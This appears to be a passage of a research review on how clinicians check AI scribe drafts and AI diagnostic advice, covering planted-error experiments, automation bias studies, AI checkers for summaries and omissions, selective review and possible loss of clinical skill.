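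These cases show that errors get past review, but not how often. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to send in a story, which makes errors look more common than they are. But many patients never read their notes, and those who find a mistake may not know that a scribe was involved. In the poll, nearly 90% of people who had had an appointment in the past year said they weren't aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one.

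The cases also don't show that scribes have made records worse, as Healthwatch England acknowledges. In another of its surveys, which was not about scribes, one in four adults had spotted errors in their NHS records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. These included missing diagnoses and medications.

An error can also survive after a reviewer has found it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His GP practice used an AI tool called Annie to summarise incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but Annie's summary listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

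An NHS representative told Nolan that the staff member who reviewed the summary had noticed the mistake and started correcting it, but was then distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The false diagnoses were discovered when the man went for a routine blood test and a nurse questioned them.

### What edit logs can't show

The reviewer of the London summary read it and corrected the errors, but the corrections were lost, and the saved text was identical to the AI's version. In an edit log, the summary would look as if nobody had checked it, because the log only compares the AI's draft with the saved text.

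Hospitals may use edit logs to monitor their clinicians. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes are heavily edited or not edited at all, as an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant. This is an easy way to notice a change, but the log won't show its cause. If the share of unedited notes rose from 15% to 40%, the supplier might have improved the drafts, or the doctors might have stopped reading them. A hospital would need to check the accuracy of some of the notes to find out which.

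Logs of signed notes also leave out the drafts that clinicians rejected. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers a network of emergency departments where clinicians started 17,780 recordings, but only 13,400 led to a signed AI note. Some clinicians may have thrown away a bad draft and written their own note, which would be a successful review. Others may have started a recording by mistake or given up on it. If bad drafts account for much of the missing quarter, the signed notes would make the scribe look better than it was and understate how much correction its drafts needed.

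Counting the errors that clinicians miss means comparing signed notes with what happened in the consultation, which usually requires a recording. Many organisations delete their recordings soon after sign-off, so a hospital that wants this count has to arrange in advance to keep a sample, with patients' knowledge, and pay someone to listen to it.

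## How often do clinicians miss errors planted by researchers?

In the experiment most relevant to AI drafts, doctors missed about two thirds of the errors researchers had planted in draft replies to patients, and most of the doctors still called the drafts safe. Clinicians also do worse when an AI system gives them wrong advice on a diagnosis. But an AI that sometimes misleads them can make them more accurate overall if it is right often enough.

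### How the experiments work

In a **planted-error experiment**, researchers insert known errors into AI output and count how many participants catch them. Suppose they change the dose of a blood pressure tablet in a draft note from 5 milligrams to 10, then give the note to 20 GPs. If seven GPs correct the dose, 13 have missed it. Researchers can't get that figure from an edit log, because the log doesn't show which drafts contained errors.

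A doctor who gives a wrong diagnosis after reading a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. To measure the harm from the suggestion, researchers also need to know how doctors do on the same cases without AI. Many experiments compare only right advice with wrong advice. The difference in doctors' accuracy then includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice, so it overstates the harm.

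### Four flawed replies to patients

Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor read 18 messages from fictitious patients and edited an AI-drafted reply to each before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious flaw. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, and one failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

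In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the four flawed drafts on average. Only five caught the flaw involving the child, and at least 13 missed each of the other three. One doctor dealt with all four flaws, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

Each flawed draft was sent unedited by 35% to 45% of the doctors, or at most nine. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each draft, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. Those replies would have looked as if someone had checked them in a hospital's edit log.

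Afterwards, 19 of the 20 doctors said the drafts were helpful, 18 said they were trustworthy and 15 said they were safe to use. These ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted flaw and doctors had no reason to mark the tool down for errors they hadn't noticed. This also means that a hospital can't find out whether review is working by asking the reviewers.

The four flaws differed in severity. A typo in a drug name may be harmless if the patient can still tell which drug it is, but a parent who thinks a child with ketoacidosis has a stomach bug may wait too long to go to hospital. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Some probably would have, but a doctor writing from scratch has to decide what might be wrong with the child, whereas a doctor with a draft can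 start by checking whether it reads well.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment on advice, predates most clinical use of language models. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

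When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists had over 15 years of experience on average, and Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he had not expected the wrong suggestions to affect them. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how serious a finding was.

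The experiment didn't compare the radiologists' accuracy with and without suggestions, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy rather than right ones raising it. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, for example, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

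*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this literature by Sánchez (2026), describes a smaller study that did include unaided reading. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less when they had the AI. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a flag as reassurance. A doctor reading a scribe's note could similarly take a symptom's absence from the note as a sign that the patient didn't have it.

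### More recent experiments on advice

Doctors taught about AI's weaknesses still follow its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

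Doctors who saw only unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%. These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw sound recommendations. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations. The trial had no group that worked without AI.

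In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to spot maceration, skin softened and damaged by moisture, in photographs of wounds. Participants first judged wounds unaided and then with an AI's recommendations, some of which were wrong. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a right answer by ten, and a wrong one reduced them correspondingly. The AI's overall effect compared with the unaided round was unclear.

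*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes that tenfold figure as an increase in the probability of a right decision, which is possible only if participants had been right less than a tenth of the time. A tenfold increase in the odds, by contrast, could mean being right 80% of the time instead of 29%, which is still a large effect. Participants' stated trust in AI had no significant effect on their accuracy.

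*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists in Ankara on written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case had two versions, one with a sound AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. The trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 84.0% of cases with a sound estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Each version went to a randomly chosen set of trainees, so differences in case difficulty can't explain the gap.

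Nearly all of that difference came from the junior trainees, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For cancers that the AI had rated too low, it fell from 92% to 48%, though each percentage comes from only 25 answers. Accuracy barely changed among trainees in their fourth or fifth year (90.7% and 89.3%). This study had no unaided group either, so the juniors might have done badly on some of the cases even without the AI.

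*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an ordinary consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. In 140 of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran without showing the doctor its output. The researchers planted no errors, because the assistant's main suggestion was already wrong in more than a third of the consultations.

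When the doctors could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 (40%), so most of the matches in the first group were probably errors the doctors would have made anyway rather than automation bias. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from a 3-point decrease to a 37-point increase, so the study doesn't establish that the doctors followed wrong advice at all.

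The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often the doctors' first diagnosis was right. When the AI was right, the doctors were right in about 82% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and 64% if they couldn't. When the AI was wrong, they were right in about 12% if they could see its suggestion and 30% if they couldn't, but these estimates are based on only six and 14 correct diagnoses, respectively.

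| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy without AI | With correct AI | With wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Not measured | 80% to 82% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Eye-tracking study in Sánchez | 10 screening readers | 71% of the cancers the AI missed | Not comparable | 39% of the same cancers |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 doctors | Not measured | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
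| Kücking and colleagues | 223 physicians and nurses | Similar to accuracy with AI overall | Odds ten times as high | Odds correspondingly lower |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 trainee radiologists | Not measured | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | 51% overall (64% where the AI was right, 30% where it was wrong) | About 82% | About 12% |

### Why do clinicians accept wrong output?

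Biro and colleagues suspect that their doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. People who monitor a reliable machine tend to become less watchful, which would make rare errors harder to catch than common ones. Testing this would require varying the share of flawed drafts to see whether the catch rate changes, which none of the experiments above did.

Fluent writing might also lead clinicians to miss errors, since a confident, well-written paragraph may seem more reliable than it is. Sánchez calls this plausible but found no direct test of it. Clinicians can be misled without fluent writing, though, because the radiologists in Cologne followed a suggested category on a scale, with no persuasive text accompanying it.

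There is some indirect evidence of anchoring, in which the first answer people see biases their later judgement towards it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), clinicians with AI help wrote down their own diagnoses of difficult kidney cases before they saw GPT-5's suggestions.

Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the clinician saw a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers with which the AI agreed, so fewer than 69 were at risk. Clinicians also kept many of their own mistakes. GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where they had started out wrong, and they corrected only 85. This fits the idea that people anchor on whichever answer comes first. But the trial can't isolate the effect of order because it never showed the AI's answer first, which is the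 order clinicians always face with an AI scribe's draft.

Clinicians may also defer more when an answer is hard to check, as a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Liu and colleagues, found. This could explain why senior trainees in Ankara resisted wrong estimates while far more experienced radiologists in Cologne did not. The trainees could compare the estimate with a written description of the findings, whereas the radiologists had to interpret an image. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

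There is little evidence on time pressure, although most doctors would probably give it as the explanation. Biro and colleagues list burnout and workload among the possible causes but did not vary either. Cusacovich and colleagues checked whether the AI helped less when a doctor had handled more cases in the previous two hours. It seemed to, but the result was inconclusive, and it was for overall accuracy rather than deference to wrong suggestions.

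The eye-tracking study comes closest to direct evidence of a cause, because readers paid less attention to cancers the AI had missed. Misjudged trust in the AI also seems to matter. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors reasoned better about cases with planted errors when they saw ratings of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be.

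Little of this may be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about as much under either label. The specialists at OLVG who skimmed junior doctors' notes before signing them were relying on people in much the same way.

### Would clinicians do better or worse in a real clinic?

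The samples are small, which makes the results imprecise but not biased. If 13 of 20 doctors miss a flaw, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 43% to 82%. The small number of planted errors is a bigger problem. Biro and colleagues chose four, and they could have found a very different rate with four subtler or more obvious ones. Small studies with dramatic results may also be easier to publish, which would make the miss rates in the literature too high overall.

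Errors in these experiments are usually more common than in practice. They affected 22% of the message drafts, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan. These high rates exaggerate the total damage that an AI tool would do. But if people become less watchful when errors are rare, clinicians would miss a larger share of errors in practice than they do in the experiments. For AI scribes, an error rate of 22% may be realistic, since Fox and colleagues found significant errors in nearly a third of notes by a strict standard.

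Participants may try less hard in a simulation, where no patient can be harmed, than they would with a real child who might have ketoacidosis, and that would exaggerate the miss rate. But people often take more care when they know researchers are watching, and most participants had no waiting room full of patients. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than most doctors can spend checking a draft.

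What participants know about the tool also matters. In an earlier wound study that Kücking describes in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, the researchers told participants that they would see recommendations but not that some could be wrong. Clinicians who use a scribe generally know that it makes mistakes, so they may be more careful. Unlike the doctors in the message experiment, they were also present at the consultation, so the two-thirds miss rate is probably too high for a doctor reviewing a scribe's note straight after a visit. It may be more accurate for a busy doctor answering a message from someone else's patient.

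Clinicians may not learn from experience which AI outputs to distrust. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system wrongly told physicians that some fictitious patients were more sensitive to a treatment than others. The physicians then treated a series of patients and saw results showing that all of them were equally sensitive, but struggled to learn this. Feedback in a clinic is usually slower and less clear, and a doctor who signs a note with an invented allergy may never hear about the error.

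The age of the AI models matters less in these studies than in studies of draft accuracy, because researchers wrote most of the planted errors themselves. A wrong dose is no easier to spot when a newer model wrote the text around it. If better models make fewer errors, clinicians will have fewer to miss, but they may miss a larger share of those that remain.

These experiments are strong evidence that qualified clinicians can let serious errors through, but only weak evidence of how often they do so at work. Biases in the experiments could make the rate look higher or lower than it is, and nobody has measured how large those biases are.

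### When AI helps in spite of automation bias

An AI tool can improve clinicians' accuracy overall even if its wrong advice sometimes misleads them. The net effect depends on how much right advice helps, how much wrong advice harms, and how often the AI is right. In the Spanish consultations, seeing the AI's suggestion raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 18 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 18 when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, the assistant would improve accuracy overall if it was right more than half the time, and it was right in about 64% of the consultations where doctors could see its suggestions.

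The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the list included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a statistically significant gain. The comparison favoured the AI because doctors without it could not look anything up, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. The benefit appeared to come from the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter the doctors did slightly better alone. But the researchers defined a case as hard if doctors without AI had got it wrong. Some of those doctors may have been unlucky, which would make the AI look more helpful on hard cases and less helpful on easy ones than it was.

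The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues found a larger gain. Clinicians with GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. In this trial, clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting right suggestions than by accepting wrong ones. The paper also cites *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use LLMs scored 71.4% with an unmodified model and 42.6% without one.

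Not every trial has found a benefit. Sánchez describes one by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians without GPT-4 could use their normal reference sources, which may partly explain the small difference.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a Swedish trial of 105,934 women undergoing breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The radiologists were presumably as prone to automation bias as those in the experiments, but their AI was wrong far less often than the 12 cases in 40 used in an experiment. Sánchez suggests that the kind of output also matters. A radiologist can inspect a spot the AI has marked,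 whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

The equivalent comparison for drafts is with what clinicians would have written themselves. In the study of Indian eye surgeons, colleagues judged edited AI drafts harmful half as often as answers written from scratch. Biro and colleagues made no such comparison, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the 20 doctors would have sent fewer dangerous replies without the drafts.

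## What makes clinicians better or worse at checking?

Researchers have tested several ways of helping clinicians check AI output, mostly on diagnostic advice and rarely on notes. The gains are modest, and some apparent safeguards, such as citations, may make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer. A second AI can verify most of what a draft contains but misses most omissions. Using AI may also weaken the skills clinicians need for checking, though researchers have measured this directly only in colonoscopy.

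### Links from the draft to its source

A draft can link each sentence to the part of the transcript or record it came from. The GP in the invented consultation could click on "no leg swelling" and see, without searching, that nobody had mentioned legs. The links would not show her that the draft was missing a sentence about the blood pressure tablets.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries of heart failure patients' records. Each summary ended with references to the source notes. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient, sometimes with only the record and sometimes with the summary as well. They took an average of 9.5 minutes with the summary and 10.3 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and were about equally accurate. They particularly valued the references,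 yet they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. Some disliked scrolling to the bottom to find a source. The study didn't test summaries without references, so it can't show whether the references prevented any errors.

References can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

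When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they judged that no source supported the AI. They kept it in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they judged that at least one source did. This doesn't prove that the sources changed their minds, because physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more inclined to see a source as supporting the AI.

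A link to a transcript should be easier to judge than a citation to a textbook, because the clinician only has to check whether the patient mentioned an allergy, for example. But if a drug name was transcribed incorrectly, a link to the transcript would make the error look confirmed.

### Marks on uncertain passages

Software could also highlight the words most likely to be wrong, such as a dose that was hard to hear, so that clinicians focus on them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with programmers using AI-written code. Highlighting suitable parts of the code helped, and the results favoured choosing those parts with a model that predicts what people will edit. The programmers wanted few highlights, and preferred no suggestion to one covered in them. One programmer noticed that a piece of code was faulty because "it was missing a case", which no highlight could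 show.

The closest clinical evidence on marking doubtful words in a note comes from the experiment with behavioural nudges, but its accuracy ratings applied to whole recommendations. Marks inside a note would have to be more precise, and would work only if the software could identify which words were doubtful. When a scribe recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy, a mark on "aspirin" might have prompted the doctor to ask again.

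### Showing the AI's reasoning

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians diagnose better when they can read an AI's reasoning, which might help them find where it went wrong. Each of 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital first diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease without AI. They then saw ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally read the model's step-by-step reasoning, with a chance to revise their answers at both stages. The list improved their scores, mainly among the less experienced, but the reasoning added no significant gain.

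Yu and colleagues call the AI's output "biased" if its list left out the correct diagnosis. The odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high with a biased list as with one that included the correct diagnosis (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868). Reading the reasoning did not reduce this effect, as the odds were then 54 times as high (7 to 6,921).

The intervals are so wide that the multiples mean little. A physician who started with the wrong diagnosis was also unlikely to improve with a list that didn't contain the right one, so many of these cases show a lack of help rather than harm. Still, the study gives no sign that reading the reasoning protects doctors. Sánchez offers a possible explanation for such results. AI explanations often don't reflect how the system reached its answer, and a persuasive one can increase trust without helping anyone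 tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### Shorter drafts

A shorter draft gives the clinician more time for each line, which should help them catch errors. But none of the studies described so far tested this by varying the length of a draft and counting the errors that clinicians missed.

Removing repetition seems the safest way to shorten a note. In the corrected notes that Fox and colleagues used to test AI checkers, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. But removing repetition may also hide errors that a reader would notice when two mentions of a dose disagree. Further cuts would remove facts altogether and leave the clinician more omissions to judge. Shorter drafts would therefore probably help clinicians catch invented content more than omissions.

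### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Clinicians who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can't anchor on the AI's when forming that first answer. The kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues used this order, and wrong suggestions almost never overturned a right first answer. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first. They then changed 23 of their 521 right answers (4%) to wrong ones and corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers.

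The 4% figure makes the physicians look more resistant to wrong advice than they were, because the AI usually agreed with their right answers. When it wrongly disagreed, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). As in the kidney trial, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done if they had seen it first.

The same idea could work for notes. Before opening the draft, the GP could list the points it must contain, such as the stopped tablets, the clear chest and the follow-up plan. She could then look for specific facts instead of having to notice that something was missing. A similar change improved AI checkers, as described below, but it may help people less, and writing the list would take some of the time that the scribe saves.

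### Training and protected time

Training is supposed to make clinicians more sceptical and teach them where errors occur. Doctors in Pakistan who had received AI training still followed wrong advice, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, so the trial can't show how much the training helped.

Specific warnings are probably more useful than general ones. A doctor who knows that AI scribes add made-up physical examinations to notes of telephone calls can check for them. Training could also give doctors feedback they rarely get in the clinic. For example, they could review drafts with planted errors and then see which errors they missed.

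Protected review time means setting aside part of the schedule for checking, ideally while the doctor still remembers the visit. It might prevent accidents like the one in London, where a distracted reviewer saved the wrong version of a summary. If each draft takes 45 seconds to read, as estimated for emergency department drafts, a clinic of 20 patients would need 15 minutes for reading alone.

The evidence that time pressure affects review is mostly anecdotal. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, clinicians described productivity incentives as one influence on how they reviewed AI notes. More time alone may not be enough, because the doctors in Pakistan had plenty of time and wrong advice still misled them.

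### A second AI to check what the draft contains

Hospitals can also have a second AI compare each draft with its source and flag possible errors before the clinician reads it. AI can do this much faster than people. *Artificial Authority* describes a system that rated a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. However, the system scored overall quality instead of searching for individual errors.

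*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker for summaries of hospital stays. It splits the summary into short statements and searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record. In one example, the checker flagged a statement that doctors had put a patient on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock, because the nursing notes listed a procedure as the reason.

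Fox and colleagues report that the best version of the checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%). *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying dataset, which contains 13,070 statements from AI-written and human-written summaries for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority view usually counted as the correct answer.

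In the 2025 version, clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5% of statements, and Chung and colleagues suggest that their checker is better than the average clinician. But the comparison favours the AI, because the researchers compared it with a majority view, in which individual mistakes tend to cancel out, while they compared clinicians with one another. An individual clinician would probably also agree more often with the majority than with one colleague.

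High overall agreement can also hide missed errors. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a checker could score well by recognising these and still miss many unsupported ones. The correct answer was least certain for the doubtful statements. When at least one clinician thought a statement was unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time.

The checker treats the record as true, so it can accept an error in the draft that matches an old error in the record. It is also less reliable on information that only the clinician knows. Agreement was lower for summaries written by doctors, who had sources that were missing from the record, and Chung and colleagues expect a similar fall when clinicians edit an AI draft. A hospital might therefore get better results by running the checker before the clinician edits the draft. For a consultation note, the checker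 would also need the transcript, because much of what a patient says is not yet in the record.

### Can an AI checker find what is missing?

VeriFact doesn't look for omissions, but the checkers in the companion paper to the Fox audit do. Most of them did little better than chance at telling a note with an omission from the complete version. That test was easier than real use in one respect, because a hospital has only the draft. Fox and colleagues therefore also measured how often each checker flagged a note when given only that note.

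| Checker in the study by Fox and colleagues | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score from 0 to 10 on accuracy and completeness, eight votes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| The team's own working checker, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
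| Lists and looks for the facts in one step, with more computation for reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking a model whether anything was missing mainly made it flag more notes, including complete ones. Listing the facts first worked better, presumably because each fact gave the model something specific to look for. On ten notes where the step-by-step method disagreed with the best ordinary checker, a physician who didn't know which result came from which checker agreed with the step-by-step method every time. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

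Suppose that 18 of every 100 drafts have an important omission, as physicians found in Taylor and colleagues' California pilot. The last checker in the table would flag about seven of those 18, miss the other 11, and wrongly flag about five complete notes. These figures may be optimistic, because when Fox and colleagues tried their checkers on notes from commercial scribes, the cut-offs for flagging a note no longer worked as they had in the benchmark and needed resetting.

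Both fact-listing methods failed to catch an omission when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere. Such omissions are probably less dangerous because a careful reader can still find the fact, though perhaps under an unexpected heading.

A checker might also make clinicians less careful, as the AI seems to have done with the mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study. Suppose a clinician would find half of all omissions herself and the checker finds 37%. If they work independently, together they will find about 68%. But if she stops looking for omissions in unflagged notes, they will find at most 37%, less than the half she would have found alone.

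The checker may also share the scribe's weaknesses and miss its errors. VeriFact's experiments used the same language model to write and judge the summaries. A checker that relies on the scribe's transcript can't detect words that were transcribed incorrectly.

### Checking only the risky passages

In **selective review**, the clinician checks the passages most likely to contain a dangerous error and accepts the rest after a quick look or none. A hospital could choose these passages by subject, such as medication and allergies, or use an AI checker to mark them. This is one of the few ways a better AI could greatly reduce review time, because otherwise the clinician still has to read everything.

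Doctors who choose what to check by subject would leave many errors unchecked. A doctor who checked perfectly for the six most common errors in the Fox audit and nothing else would still miss about 40% of the audit's findings. One of the six is omitted diagnoses, which she can't find by rereading a marked passage. Checking only what an AI flags depends on how good the flags are, and they are still poor for omissions.

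Breast screening has had more success with a similar approach. Sánchez reports that AI support in the Swedish trial raised cancer detection while reducing radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Standard screening used two readers, so a fall of that size suggests that most mammograms had only one. But selective review of notes would go further, because some passages would have no human reader.

Clinicians may also refuse to check only some of a tool's output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, gave three physicians 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients with long-term conditions were following their treatment. Each section appeared next to a chart of the relevant data. The system labelled each case urgent, needing attention or stable, and automatically treated it as urgent if the patient had missed an essential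 task such as measuring their blood pressure.

The physicians estimated that they changed an average of 8.3% of the content. They raised one minor safety concern and no serious ones. Even so, they felt they had to check everything because they remained responsible for the reports. They rated the time saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant it took as long as writing the report themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which more accurate drafts don't shorten the review.

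This is a very small pilot, and the time savings are questionnaire ratings, not measurements. One physician rated the effort as worse than writing by hand and another as slightly better. The physicians were also using an unfamiliar system in a study and might have checked less after a hundred good drafts. In everyday practice, some clinicians who use AI scribes admit they trust them more than they should. So some clinicians may be reviewing selectively without a policy that tells them which passages are safe to skip.

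### Measured loss of skill

Checking depends on skills that clinicians may practise less once AI does part of the work. In his review, Sánchez found only one study that directly measured such a loss of skill, and it concerned colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software that marks suspected growths on the screen increased the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another.

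Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had started using such software performed without it. They looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Of these, 795 took place in the three months before the software came into routine use, and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

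The main objection is that the study wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may have changed. For example, if doctors preferred to use the software on patients who were likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and longer-term trends. The study covers only a few months in one country, so it can't show whether a loss would last or occur elsewhere.

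Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to on-screen prompts and look less carefully without them, and a reminder could be enough to fix that. The fall was also smaller than the gains of about 9 to 14 percentage points in the two trials. If those gains hold in ordinary use, patients could be better off as long as the software is running, and the risk would mostly be to patients examined without it.

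This result is hard to apply to scribes because spotting an adenoma is a visual task, whereas a scribe takes over writing. The study is a reason to measure how doctors' unaided work changes after they adopt AI, but it doesn't show whether doctors who use scribes become worse at diagnosis or at checking notes.

### Is writing the note part of clinical reasoning?

For AI scribes, loss of skill is still mostly a prediction. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Beyond productivity* (2026), a review by Seuren, Williams and Cresswell, argues that taking notes by hand helps clinicians to reason and to reflect on what the patient said. If a scribe takes the notes, clinicians may remember less and develop fewer skills. The review also recognises that a clinician with less to write can give more attention to the conversation or to complex tasks.

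The argument is plausible. To write "cough, probably viral", the GP has to judge how likely a virus is and whether anything contradicts it. She might notice only while writing that the man's dizziness needs an explanation. If the draft already contains a sensible sentence, she can accept it without making those judgments.

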